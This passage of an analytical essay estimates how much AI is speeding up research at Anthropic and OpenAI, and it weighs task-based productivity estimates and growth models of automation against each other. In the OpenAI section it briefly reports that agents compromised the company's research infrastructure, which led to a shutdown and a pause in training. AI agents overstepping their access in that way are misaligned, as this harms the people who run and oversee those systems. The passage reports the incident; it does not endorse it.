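Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10 to allow for diminishing returns to research. The human workforce grows at about its old rate, so AI's contribution must keep rising to hold progress at the doubled pace. Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to that estimate. If the staff overestimate as much as the developers in METR's early-2025 trial did, the true figure is about 8.

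Cotra's estimate assumes that AI produced the doubling without extra experiment compute. The next table uses Greenblatt's formula to compare that case with Tadepalli's, in which compute rises in step with researchers' productivity. It shows the hours people still work for the same research output as a share of the hours it took before AI.

| Overall progress | Researcher speedup, same compute | Hours left | Researcher speedup, matching compute | Hours left |
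|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 3.7 | 27 percent | 2.1 | 49 percent |
| 2 times | 5.3 | 19 percent | 2.5 | 40 percent |
| 3 times | 12 | 8 percent | 4 | 25 percent |
| 5 times | 34 | 3 percent | 7 | 14 percent |

If Anthropic kept its experiment compute on the old trend, its people already work only about a fifth to a quarter of the old hours for the same research, and tripling the pace would cut that to 8 percent. If it bought matching compute, they may still work close to half the old hours, and tripling the pace would cut that to a quarter. The benchmark scores fit both scenarios, and the data on compute and algorithmic progress that could show which is right are largely redacted.

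METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. METR also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it could soon. At a doubled pace, people can still direct the important work because they have at least a fifth of their old hours for it. At five times the pace, with no extra compute, they would have about an hour left of each old 40-hour week, making it much harder to fit in work that only people can do.

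### Anthropic's threshold of two

The difference between a speedup of 1.9 and one of 2.1 matters for Anthropic's rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles risks from its models, includes a threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, Anthropic crosses this threshold when its overall progress is, or will soon be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. The doubling must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more compute or other inputs.

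Anthropic's August 2026 risk report said that AI had sped up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the version METR read in private was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

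The risk report describes Anthropic's position on July 15, as Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of that date was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. By early November, Anthropic had told investors in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic had already met it.

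The evidence doesn't establish whether Anthropic has reached its policy's threshold of 2. The confidence interval around 1.9 includes 2, and the policy uses a different baseline from METR's. If AI was already helping in 2025, METR's starting rate was too high and the true speedup is larger. If progress was unusually slow then, which METR lists as a possible error, the speedup is smaller. Tadepalli's argument is relevant to the requirement that AI cause the speedup, because the policy separates AI's contribution from acceleration in compute.

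The threshold at least measures speed. METR (2026) had criticized Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking that AI could substantially accelerate research before automating all of it. A company that watched only for full automation could double its research pace without noticing that anything relevant had changed.

### Why 26 percent led by AI is not a 26 percent gain

Anthropic also measures how much of its research AI leads. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, rates the work on a scale of autonomy. At the level called "AI collaborates", people and Claude share the work. Above that, Claude leads and people supervise, and at the top the work is fully autonomous. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent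 was at or above "AI collaborates", and none of the work measured was fully autonomous.

The 26 percent figure measures who leads the work, not how long it takes. Suppose the work Claude led would have taken 26 percent of people's hours before AI and now takes none, and that nothing else changed. People would still do the other 74 percent, so the speedup would be 1/0.74, or 1.35. If an unlimited supply of AI-led work could partly substitute for the rest, the speedup would be larger, at most 1.8 with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

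Two things move the real figure away from 1.35. Claude also speeds up much of the work it doesn't lead, which raises the speedup, and people spend time supervising the work it does lead, which lowers it. Take 10 percent of the old hours for work below "AI collaborates" and assume AI doesn't help with it. The other 64 percent is collaborative. Let c be how many times faster collaborative work goes, and h the share of the old time that people spend supervising AI-led work. Then:

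speedup = 1 / (0.10 + 0.64/c + 0.26h)

| Speed of collaborative work | No supervision | Supervision takes 25 percent of old time | Supervision takes 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.35 | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| 1.5 times | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 2 times | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 4 times | 3.8 | 3.1 | 2.6 |

Most of the gain comes from the collaborative work because there is much more of it. If AI doubled the speed of that work and supervision took a quarter of the old time, the speedup would be 2.1, close to what METR's benchmark estimate implies for researchers if Anthropic also bought matching compute. The index alone isn't enough to determine which row applies because it doesn't measure how much faster people work when they collaborate with Claude.

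Claude does much of the rating, which is a weakness because a model might give too much credit to another copy of itself. But a moderate error in the 26 percent would barely change the speedup. If ten of those points belonged under "AI collaborates", the speedup would fall from 2.1 to 2.0. An error at the lower end matters more when AI gets very fast, because the work it can't help with eventually limits the speedup. If that work takes 10 percent of the old hours, the speedup can't exceed 10, even with no supervision, and at 5 percent the limit is 20.

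If the 26 percent were a share of current working hours rather than pre-AI hours, freeing those hours would multiply Anthropic's existing speedup by 1.35. If the work Claude leads includes Cadillac tasks, which people would not have done without AI, they would inflate the share without saving anyone time.

Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research will plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year. Even if Claude led all of the research, the speedup could not exceed 4 times if supervision took a quarter of the time the work used to take, or 20 times if it took 5 percent. The limit disappears only when no work needs human supervision, and in August Anthropic found no work that could be done without it.

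### Uneven success at OpenAI

OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 18, 2026) that in October its agents completed 46 percent of the tasks from researchers that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs finished models for users.

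Kwa's model of a single task converts these rates into speedups. The table below assumes that every kind of task takes a person three hours, and that instructing the agent and checking the result take 30 minutes. The middle column assumes that the person does every unfinished task from scratch, and the last column assumes that the agent's partial work saves half the time.

| Tasks | Completed unaided | Speedup, rest done by hand | Speedup, rest done in half the time |
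|---|---|---|---|
| All, March | 23 percent | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Inference code | 25 percent | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| All, October | 46 percent | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Monitoring training runs | 79 percent | 2.7 | 3.7 |

The last column is probably closer to what happens, since an agent that needs help has often done part of the work. OpenAI's earlier report *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) found that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. In the middle column, handing over inference code saves only 15 minutes out of three hours, so many researchers would probably write the code themselves. Researchers choose what to delegate, so the 46 percent describes only work they thought worth trying on an agent.

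People stay involved when an agent succeeds at some kinds of task more often than others, even if its average success rate looks good. If half of a project's hours go to monitoring runs and half to inference code, and people do by hand whatever the agent can't finish, the speedup is about 1.5. Making the agent perfect at monitoring would raise the speedup only to 1.8, while making it as good at inference code as it already is at monitoring would raise it to 2.7. If the project has one task of each kind and success on one is unrelated to success on the other, the agent completes both unaided only one time in five.

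In September, OpenAI wrote that it expected the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. Agents had taken on more kinds of work since January, but high-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of the text they produced. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the company's statement that "humans are still central to AI development". Using agents to monitor training runs can save human hours without saving elapsed time, because a run takes just as long whether a person or an agent watches it.

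Agents' working hours are an even weaker measure of speed. In mid-August, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day a person worked. If an agent's hour were worth as much as a person's, output would have been about four times what people alone could produce. But agents can spend hours on an attempt that fails, or work in parallel on several versions when a researcher keeps only one. Spending is no better a guide, because it also measures input rather than output. At list prices, the median researcher's daily use of AI grew from more than $600 in August to $2,400 in the November report.

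In August, the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record, counting only researchers who ran any. OpenAI notes that use of its coding agent, Codex, rose at the same time, but also that its available compute had grown significantly since 2025. At Anthropic, too, either more productive staff or more compute for experiments could explain faster research.

People can also slow research on purpose. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training and later restored it with more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In August it put further limits on its most capable model, Astra, because of possible cyberattack abilities. The next week, the computing power allocated to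 reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59 percent, but researchers made up about 85 percent of the drop by moving work to other models. OpenAI's figures don't show whether the substitute experiments were as valuable.

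## Adding up time saved on tasks across the economy

AI laboratories and software firms employ a small part of the workforce. To estimate the effect on a whole country, economists usually add up the time AI saves on individual tasks. Anthropic did this in November 2025 and concluded that the models available then could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US productivity growth for a decade. Its next calculation gave 0.6 to 2.6 points, depending on how it treated failed tasks and tasks that rely on one another.

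### Hulten's theorem

The method is based on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978 about total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from given amounts of labor and capital. If a task becomes slightly cheaper, total factor productivity rises by the percentage saving times the task's cost as a share of national income. The total effect is the sum over all tasks. The result assumes competitive markets without distortions.

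Suppose that workers earn 60 percent of national income, that report writing accounts for 5 percent of all pay, and that AI cuts the time needed to write a report by 20 percent. The saving is 1 percent of all pay, or 0.6 percent of national income, so total factor productivity rises by 0.6 percent. If businesses also invest enough for capital to keep pace with output, output per hour rises by 1 percent, which is the 0.6 percent gain divided by workers' 0.6 share of income.

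Hulten's theorem weights each saving by the task's share of costs before the change. That works for small changes because the share hardly moves. But if AI cuts the time to write a report by 80 percent, and people still want the same number of reports relative to everything else they produce, report writing shrinks from 5 percent of working time to about 1 percent. A further percentage cut in report-writing time then saves only about a fifth as much as the same cut would have saved at first.

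Economists often measure the time saved on a task as the logarithm of the ratio of old time to new time. Multiplying this by the task's original share assumes that the share never changes, which is true only if the elasticity of substitution is one. In the example, people would have to want enough additional reports to keep spending 5 percent of their time on them. The table shows the percentage increase in output per hour in the example.

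| Time saved on reports | Share stays at 5 percent (σ = 1) | Fixed proportions (σ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 50 percent | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| 80 percent | 8.4 | 4.2 |
| 99 percent | 25.9 | 5.2 |

The last column uses Amdahl's formula, which cannot give more than 5.3 percent here. The choice between the columns makes little difference for a time saving of 20 percent, but it changes the answer by a factor of two for the 80 percent that Anthropic found.

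### 1.8 points a year from 100,000 conversations

For Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimated how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long the person spent on it with AI. By these estimates, the average task would have taken 1.4 hours without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80 percent, to roughly 17 minutes.

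Anthropic then matched the conversations to job tasks in O\*NET. It took the logarithm of each task's speedup and weighted it by the task's share of all US pay, using official wage data and Claude's estimates of how workers divide their week. Tasks that did not appear in the conversations counted as unchanged. The weighted gains summed to about 18 percent. Anthropic assumed the whole economy would take ten years to adopt AI, which gives 1.8 points a year for output per hour and 1.1 for total factor productivity. Output per hour had grown by 1.8 percent a year since 2019, so growth would double. Anthropic presented this as an exercise and not a forecast, since it assumes that AI stays as it was in 2025.

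The times are a language model's guesses. Anthropic tested Claude on 1,000 software tasks for which developers had logged their actual hours. Claude's estimates had a correlation of 0.44 with those hours, not far below the 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts. But Claude overestimated how long short tasks took, which would exaggerate the savings on them. Anthropic had no logged hours for the conversations themselves.

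The result also implies that the tasks sped up in the conversations made up about 11 percent of all pay, if an 80 percent time saving was typical. That saving is a fivefold speedup, or 1.6 on a natural log scale, and the total gain of 0.18 divided by 1.6 is about 0.11. With fixed proportions, even an AI that did these tasks instantly could raise output per hour by only about 13 percent in total, or 1.2 points a year. The estimate of 1.8 points a year is therefore above the ceiling that Amdahl's law would set, and the economy could reach it only if people wanted much more of the work that AI speeds up.

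### Failed tasks and tasks that need each other

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) repeated the calculation in January with a million conversations from November 2025. It also used a million records from Claude's API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. Both samples again gave 1.8 points.

The match with the earlier figure is less reassuring than it looks. A larger sample contains many more rare tasks, so the researchers counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times. They explain in a footnote that they chose this cutoff because it reproduced the earlier result. Counting every task with at least 15 appearances would have given roughly 5 points a year. The method credits a task with its full speedup across the whole country once it passes the cutoff, so the choice of cutoff affects the result more than almost anything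 else in the calculation.

To allow for failures, they then multiplied each task's log gain by the share of attempts at which Claude succeeded. This lowered the estimate to 1.2 points for the conversations and 1.0 for the API. They also varied the elasticity of substitution between the tasks within an occupation, because some tasks depend on each other. For example, a teacher may plan lessons faster with AI but still spend as many hours in the classroom. The table gives the results in percentage points a year.

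| Elasticity between tasks | Conversations | API | Conversations, allowing for failures | API, allowing for failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.6 | not given | not given |

The API results vary more with the elasticity of substitution between tasks because businesses use the API for a narrower set of tasks. This narrower use leaves more of each job as a bottleneck when tasks are hard to substitute for one another, while workers gain more from specializing when tasks are easy to substitute.

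The first row is equivalent to Amdahl's law. The researchers' formula weights the speedups by the hours spent on each task before AI and assumes that workers don't move hours between tasks. At an elasticity of 0.5, it reduces to one divided by the fraction of the original hours that remains. This explains why the estimate fell by half. For a small task that becomes five times faster, the original method gives a gain of 1.6 times the task's share, while Amdahl's formula gives 0.8 times the share, which equals the hours saved.

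Even the first row allows for bottlenecks only within occupations. The researchers added up the occupations as before, which assumes an elasticity of one between them, so a shortage of electricians can't limit architects' output.

The allowance for failures is also optimistic, because it assumes that people know in advance which parts of a task Claude will get wrong and do those by hand. In Kwa's model of a single coding task, people find out only after trying, so they also lose the time they spent with the AI. With a fivefold speedup and one failure in three, Anthropic's discount leaves a speedup of 2.9, while Kwa's formula gives 1.9. Using Kwa's formula would put the estimate at 0.7 points instead of 1.2. But success rates can improve without better models. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that experienced users were more likely to get successful answers.

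### Checking after the conversation ends

Appel and colleagues introduced the allowance for failures to answer critics who said workers must validate AI output. But a success rate doesn't measure the time spent checking. People can't tell which answers are wrong without looking, so they have to check the right ones too.

The November study counts some of this work. It instructed Claude to include the time a person spent reading and reviewing answers, and any directly relevant work outside the conversation, such as running code. But Claude could see only the transcript, and Anthropic acknowledges that its estimates leave out the time people spend afterward validating the answer and refining it into a finished product.

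Suppose this later checking takes a fifth of the original time. For the average task, that is 17 minutes, about as long as the conversation itself. The person now spends 34 minutes instead of 84, so a fivefold speedup becomes 2.5-fold. Even if Claude answered instantly and writing prompts took no time, the checking alone would limit the speedup to fivefold.

The next table shows how the November estimate changes with different amounts of later checking. It assumes that accelerated tasks make up 11 percent of pay and that all of them go five times faster, not counting the checking. The last two columns are in percentage points a year.

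| Later checking, as a share of the original time | Speedup of the task | Anthropic's method | Fixed proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 10 percent | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 20 percent | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 50 percent | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Software gives a rough test of such figures. It contributes more to Anthropic's total than any other kind of work, and software developers alone account for 19 percent of it. Claude estimated that programmers spend 23 percent of their time writing and maintaining code and 15 percent analyzing and rewriting programs. If both went five times faster, Anthropic's method would predict 84 percent more output per programmer, and Amdahl's formula would predict 44 percent. The firms that Chen and Stratton studied resolved only 13.7 percent more issues after they adopted AI agents, while reviews took longer. Their figure includes engineers who never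 opened the tools, so the comparison somewhat overstates the gap between predicted and actual gains. It still suggests that the review time left out of the predictions is large.

### Work that no conversation touches

Many tasks never appear in the conversations. Anthropic found no meaningful use of Claude for supervising programmers, coordinating the installation of systems, running school clubs or keeping order in a classroom. A home inspector can write the report faster but still has to drive to the house. Restaurants, health care delivery, construction and retail contribute little to the total because few of their tasks appear in the data.

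Newer data show the same imbalance. People in computer and mathematical jobs made up about 30 percent of the Claude users who answered the survey for Anthropic's June 2026 index, and a similar share of Claude use, but only 4 percent of US workers (Anthropic, 2026). People who drive, cook or build for a living were underrepresented in both the survey and Claude sessions.

Counting unseen tasks as unchanged is cautious, since people may use other AI products for them. But the method can also count tasks as accelerated when they aren't. Appel and colleagues give the example of a conversation that their software matches to a teacher's task of giving a lecture. Claude may have helped prepare the lecture, but the teacher still has to spend an hour giving it. Likewise, a person still has to be there for any task in which their presence is part of the service.

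Cadillac tasks, which nobody would have done by hand, also inflate the total. The November study reports a curriculum that took 11 minutes with AI and would have taken 4.5 hours by hand. If the teacher would otherwise have reused last year's curriculum, the school has saved much less than 4.5 hours of labor.

### Acemoglu's lower estimate and Anthropic's revision

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu applied the same theorem in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* and found that AI would raise total factor productivity by less than 0.7 percent over ten years. Anthropic's November figures imply an increase of about 11 percent, about 16 times as much.

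Two inputs explain most of the gap. Acemoglu assumed that AI would take on a little under 5 percent of the economy's tasks, because he counted only tasks where using it would be profitable within the decade. Anthropic's figures imply about 11 percent. Acemoglu also assumed, based on early trials, that AI would cut labor costs on those tasks by about 27 percent, while Anthropic used 80 percent. On a log scale, the two savings differ by a factor of five.

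Anthropic has since moved most of the way toward Acemoglu on the second input, the gain per task. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a September working paper from the company's economics team, puts the current log gain at 0.30 to 0.45, drawing on field trials and leading firms. This range equals a speedup of 1.35 to 1.57 times and is about a quarter of the log gain estimated from the conversations. Peter McCrory worked on all three Anthropic estimates. With the lower gains, the November calculation would have given 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points a year.

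Those gains are believable because the conversations leave out the time people spend checking the AI's work and redoing failed tasks. If a third of attempts fail and people do those tasks by hand, and checking takes a fifth of the original time, a fivefold speedup falls to 1.36, or 0.31 in natural logs. Real failure rates and checking times may differ, but modest amounts of each are enough to explain the difference between the speedups in the transcripts and those in the trials.

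The September paper also drops the assumption that everybody will adopt AI. It multiplies labor's share of income, the share of tasks AI can affect, the share of those tasks AI is used for, and the gain from each use. In its "substantial" scenario for 2030, that is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, a 3.2 percent rise in total factor productivity. The full model, which lets the shares change as costs fall, gives 2.9 percent. The gap is larger with the paper's most extreme inputs, where multiplying gives 0.144 on a log scale and the full model gives about 0.126.

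In the modest scenario, AI does 4 percent of the work with a gain of 0.30, and total factor productivity in 2030 is 0.7 percent higher than without AI. Acemoglu found the same increase over about twice as long. GDP rises more, by 1.6 percent, because businesses also add capital. In the substantial scenario, GDP is 8.3 percent higher. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios, and the economists who reviewed a draft disagreed about them. Some thought the modest scenario understated what the data already showed, and some questioned whether the most extreme one should be called a scenario, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*

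### What current productivity figures can show

The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) that output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose 2.1 percent between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. That equals the average since 1947 and is slightly above the 1.8 percent average since 2019. Finding AI's contribution requires subtracting the growth that would have happened without AI, which nobody can observe. If that growth was also 2.1 percent, AI added nothing. If it was 1.67 percent, the rate that Korinek and colleagues assume for output per worker, the remaining 0.4 points may have come from AI or from anything else that changed.

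AI also still does too little of the country's work for the official figures to distinguish clearly between the estimates. Korinek and colleagues estimate that 14 percent of tasks were within AI's reach in mid-2026 and assume that people use it for a tenth of those, or about 1.4 percent of all work. With a log gain of 0.30, this would have raised output per hour by about 0.4 percent since 2024, or 0.2 points a year. With the gain of 1.6 from the conversations, it would have added about 1.1 points a year, and growth from all other causes would have had to fall to 1 percent. That is low by recent standards, so the official figures count somewhat against the larger gain per task. They don't rule it out, because the estimate of how much work AI does could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

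Productivity statistics are also too noisy to detect a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point. In the third quarter of 2025, output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent but was only 1.9 percent higher than a year before. For the fourth quarter, the Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported growth of 2.8 percent over the year, while a later report, summarized in Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*, gave 2.5 percent. The bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put growth over the year at 2.2 percent for the second quarter of 2026.

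Some of these movements had nothing to do with AI. The Productivity Institute notes that output per hour grew at an annual rate of only 0.3 percent in the first half of 2025, when companies' rush to import goods before new tariffs lowered measured GDP. Building data centers also raises output, whether or not anybody saves time by using AI. Conversely, an employee who finishes a report early and takes a longer lunch has saved time without raising output per paid hour.

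The estimates will become easier to tell apart as adoption grows. After ten years, output per hour would be about 20 percent higher under Anthropic's first estimate and about 1 percent higher under Acemoglu's. Until then, better evidence will come from comparing firms that adopted AI at different times, as Chen and Stratton did, and from counting finished work instead of minutes saved.

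## Growth models in which the remaining human tasks cap output

Anthropic and Acemoglu added up the savings from AI roughly as it existed at the time. Growth theorists study what happens over decades as machines take over more of the work and people keep the rest.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as a continuation of past automation and combine this view with a 1967 observation by the economist William Baumol. Farming became far more productive, but its share of GDP shrank because people did not want proportionally more food. Many services improved slowly and took up a growing share. Growth may therefore depend less on what an economy does well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". Aghion and colleagues also found that growth could explode if AI fully automated both production and research.

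### An economy of weak links

Economists call such essential tasks weak links. The standard example is the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, regardless of how sound the other parts were. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes how Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, uses the idea to explain why people with desktop computers roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

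Jones and Christopher Tonetti, also at Stanford, turn this into a growth model in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026). They combine tasks with the formula used earlier for accelerated and other work, but over a whole range of tasks and with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. With three equally important tasks, doubling the output of one raises total output by 14 percent, and an unlimited supply of it raises the total by only 19 percent. Halving one task's output lowers the total by 31 percent. Based on this asymmetry, Jones warns that although weak links slow the benefits of AI, someone who used an AI to hack the financial system or a virology lab could do great harm by breaking one link.

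Jones and Tonetti base their elasticity of 0.3 between tasks on research about capital and labor. A survey of that research gives a mean of 0.3, and recent papers find 0.4 to 0.7. These figures should overstate the elasticity between tasks, because firms also respond to cheaper machines by giving them new tasks. Demirer and colleagues' estimate of 0.25 for software is close to 0.3, though it measures something narrower.

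Computers are a second piece of evidence for an elasticity below one. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but information technology's share of US business income fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, because prices fell faster than use grew.

### What free software would be worth

Suppose AI did everything the software industry does, instantly and at no cost. Software is about 2 percent of US GDP. If the output of everything else stays the same, Jones and Tonetti's formula is the earlier ceiling for people who can't change jobs:

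GDP after / GDP before = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here s is the share of GDP that becomes free. GDP rises by 0.9 percent at an elasticity of 0.3, by 2 percent at 0.5, where the exponent is 1, and by 6 percent at 0.75. Hulten's theorem does not apply here because it covers only small savings.

Under strictly fixed proportions the exponent is zero, so free software adds nothing unless the economy can make more of everything else. If the people and equipment that produced software move to other work, the other 98 percent grows by a factor of 1/0.98, and total output rises by 2 percent, as Amdahl's formula would give. With the same movement and an elasticity of 0.5, the gain is 4 percent.

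Jones and Tonetti then apply the formula to all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP. If the displaced office workers stay idle, making cognitive work free raises GDP by about 19 percent at an elasticity of 0.3 and by 50 percent at 0.5. If they all took up manual work and did it as well as the people already there, GDP would rise by 48 percent at the lower elasticity, but real retraining would fall well short of that.

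### How the model uses past automation

In the model, people or machines can do any task, and firms choose whichever costs less. Suppose a worker costs $30 an hour and makes 10 units, while a machine costs $60 an hour and makes 18. Each unit costs $3 from the worker and $3.33 from the machine, so the worker keeps the job. The firm switches when the machine reaches 20 units an hour, which makes the costs equal, so it saves nothing at first. If the machine then improves by 3.6 percent a year, and wages, machine prices and the worker's output stay the same, after ten years the machine does the task for 30 percent less than the worker would.

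Jones and Tonetti's rule for the growth of total factor productivity follows from this:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (how much faster machines improve than people)

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and everything unrelated to automation. For US private business since 1950, the baseline is about −0.1 percent a year, capital's share is 35 percent, and machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Together these give productivity growth of 1.2 percent a year, almost all of it from machines.

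To get those numbers, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how many tasks machines had taken over. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list each industry's essential tasks and estimate, decade by decade, how far each ran without human involvement. By its estimate, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. In an average year, they took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did. People now do 19 percent of the tasks but earn 58 percent of the income, because machine work has become cheap.

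Jones and Tonetti then consider a scenario in which machines kept improving after 1950 but took on no new tasks. The improvements would have gone to the same few tasks, whose share of costs would have shrunk to almost nothing, so further improvements would soon have added little to growth. At least 87 percent of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared.

That percentage is sensitive to the assumptions. With an elasticity of 0.1 it is 57 percent, and with 0.5 it is 134 percent, which is more than all the growth that occurred. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, machines need to have improved only 0.1 points a year faster than people to fit the data, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth in that case. They call the measurement "heroic" and mark the paper as preliminary. In February, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI*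 (2026), a summary of a seminar by the two economists, put automation's share of past growth at around half. In the March version of the paper, about half is the figure for retail, software and car making, where they held automation at its 1987 level.

### Simulated growth to 2060 and beyond

The forward-looking part of the model adds research, which receives a fixed fraction of output. New ideas become harder to find as they accumulate. They improve machines much more than they improve people, who get better at their tasks by 0.5 percent a year, a figure Jones and Tonetti chose by introspection. Better machines take over more tasks in both research and production, which raises output and, with it, research funding.

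They run the model at two speeds. In the first, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have across private business. In the second, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points. Each speed has three possible endings: machines eventually do every task, people keep 3 percent of tasks forever, or the human share shrinks toward zero without reaching it.

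| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2 percent a year | 4.2 percent a year |
| Growth later | 2.5 percent in 2075 | 9.6 percent in 2040 |
| If machines can do every task | Growth explodes, but only after 2100 | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
| If people keep some tasks forever | Growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent | Growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent |

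The date of "infinite income" is when the model's equations break down, and it is not a prediction. At the slower speed, income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. The paths to the three outcomes also look the same for about 75 years, so growth figures from this century could not show which outcome the economy was heading for.

The faster path already looks too fast to describe the present, since it begins at twice the 2.1 percent growth in US output per hour over the latest year.

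Whether growth explodes in the third case, where the human part only shrinks toward zero, depends on how strongly growth feeds on itself. Jones and Tonetti measure this with a number Φ (phi), which they approximate as:

Φ ≈ [people's improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)] / output growth

Growth settles at a steady rate if Φ is below 1 and accelerates without end if Φ is above 1. The private business figures give (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or about 0.98, and the computer industry figures give about 2. A more exact calculation for private business gives 0.95, which implies steady growth of 19 percent a year in the very long run. But an automation rate of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7 would push the approximate figure past 1, and so would an elasticity of 0.5. ChatGPT's labels are not precise enough to distinguish automation rates a tenth of a percentage point apart. The forecast for the next few decades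 is more robust, because growth accelerates slowly when Φ is slightly above or below 1.

### Checked and autonomous work in the same economy

Jones and Tonetti count a task as automated only so far as it runs without people, whereas most AI output today is checked work. Suppose AI can do 60 percent of all work, measured by the hours it took before, and people move freely to whatever work is left. The earlier formula for the overall gain becomes:

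U = [0.6 × g^(σ−1) + 0.4]^(1/(σ−1))

If instructing the AI and checking its work take a quarter of the hours the tasks used to take, g is at most 4. With fixed proportions, U = 1/(0.6/4 + 0.4) = 1/0.55 ≈ 1.8. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, U = (0.6 × 4^(−0.5) + 0.4)^(−2) = (0.3 + 0.4)^(−2) ≈ 2.0.

If the AI's work needs no checking and costs nothing, g is unlimited and the first term disappears. The gain is then 1/0.4 = 2.5 with fixed proportions and 0.4^(−2) = 6.25 with an elasticity of 0.5. At an elasticity of one, the formula becomes U = g^0.6. The gain from checked work then stops at 4^0.6, or 2.3, while the gain from autonomous work has no ceiling. A hundredfold acceleration gives a gain of 16, and a ten-thousandfold acceleration gives about 250.

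| Elasticity | Checked, a quarter of old hours | Autonomous and free |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 6.25 |
| 1 | 2.3 | No ceiling |

The gap comes from how people spend their time. At an elasticity of 0.5 with checking, people still spend 43 percent of their time on the work AI does, and they produce 1.4 times as much of everything else. Without checking, they spend all their time on everything else and produce 2.5 times as much of it.

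Each equal cut in checking also adds more to the gain than the one before. If a third of the AI's work becomes autonomous, the figure of 2.0 rises to 2.8. It reaches 4.0 at two thirds and 6.25 when all the work is autonomous. These figures assume that unchecked work is as good as checked work, which Kwa's model of a single task shows is often false.

A growth model can overstate the gain from AI if it treats checking as an ordinary human task. Suppose people still do 55 percent of the tasks and machines do the other 45 percent at no cost. With an elasticity of 0.5, the gain would be 0.55^(−2), or 3.3. In this calculation, extra AI output can make up for a shortage of checks. If every result needs its own check before anyone can use it, the gain is 2.0.

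All the table's figures also assume that displaced workers can do the remaining 40 percent of the work. If none of them can, autonomous work raises output to 2.5 times its original level at an elasticity of 0.5, and does not raise it at all under fixed proportions.

### How long the ceiling lasts

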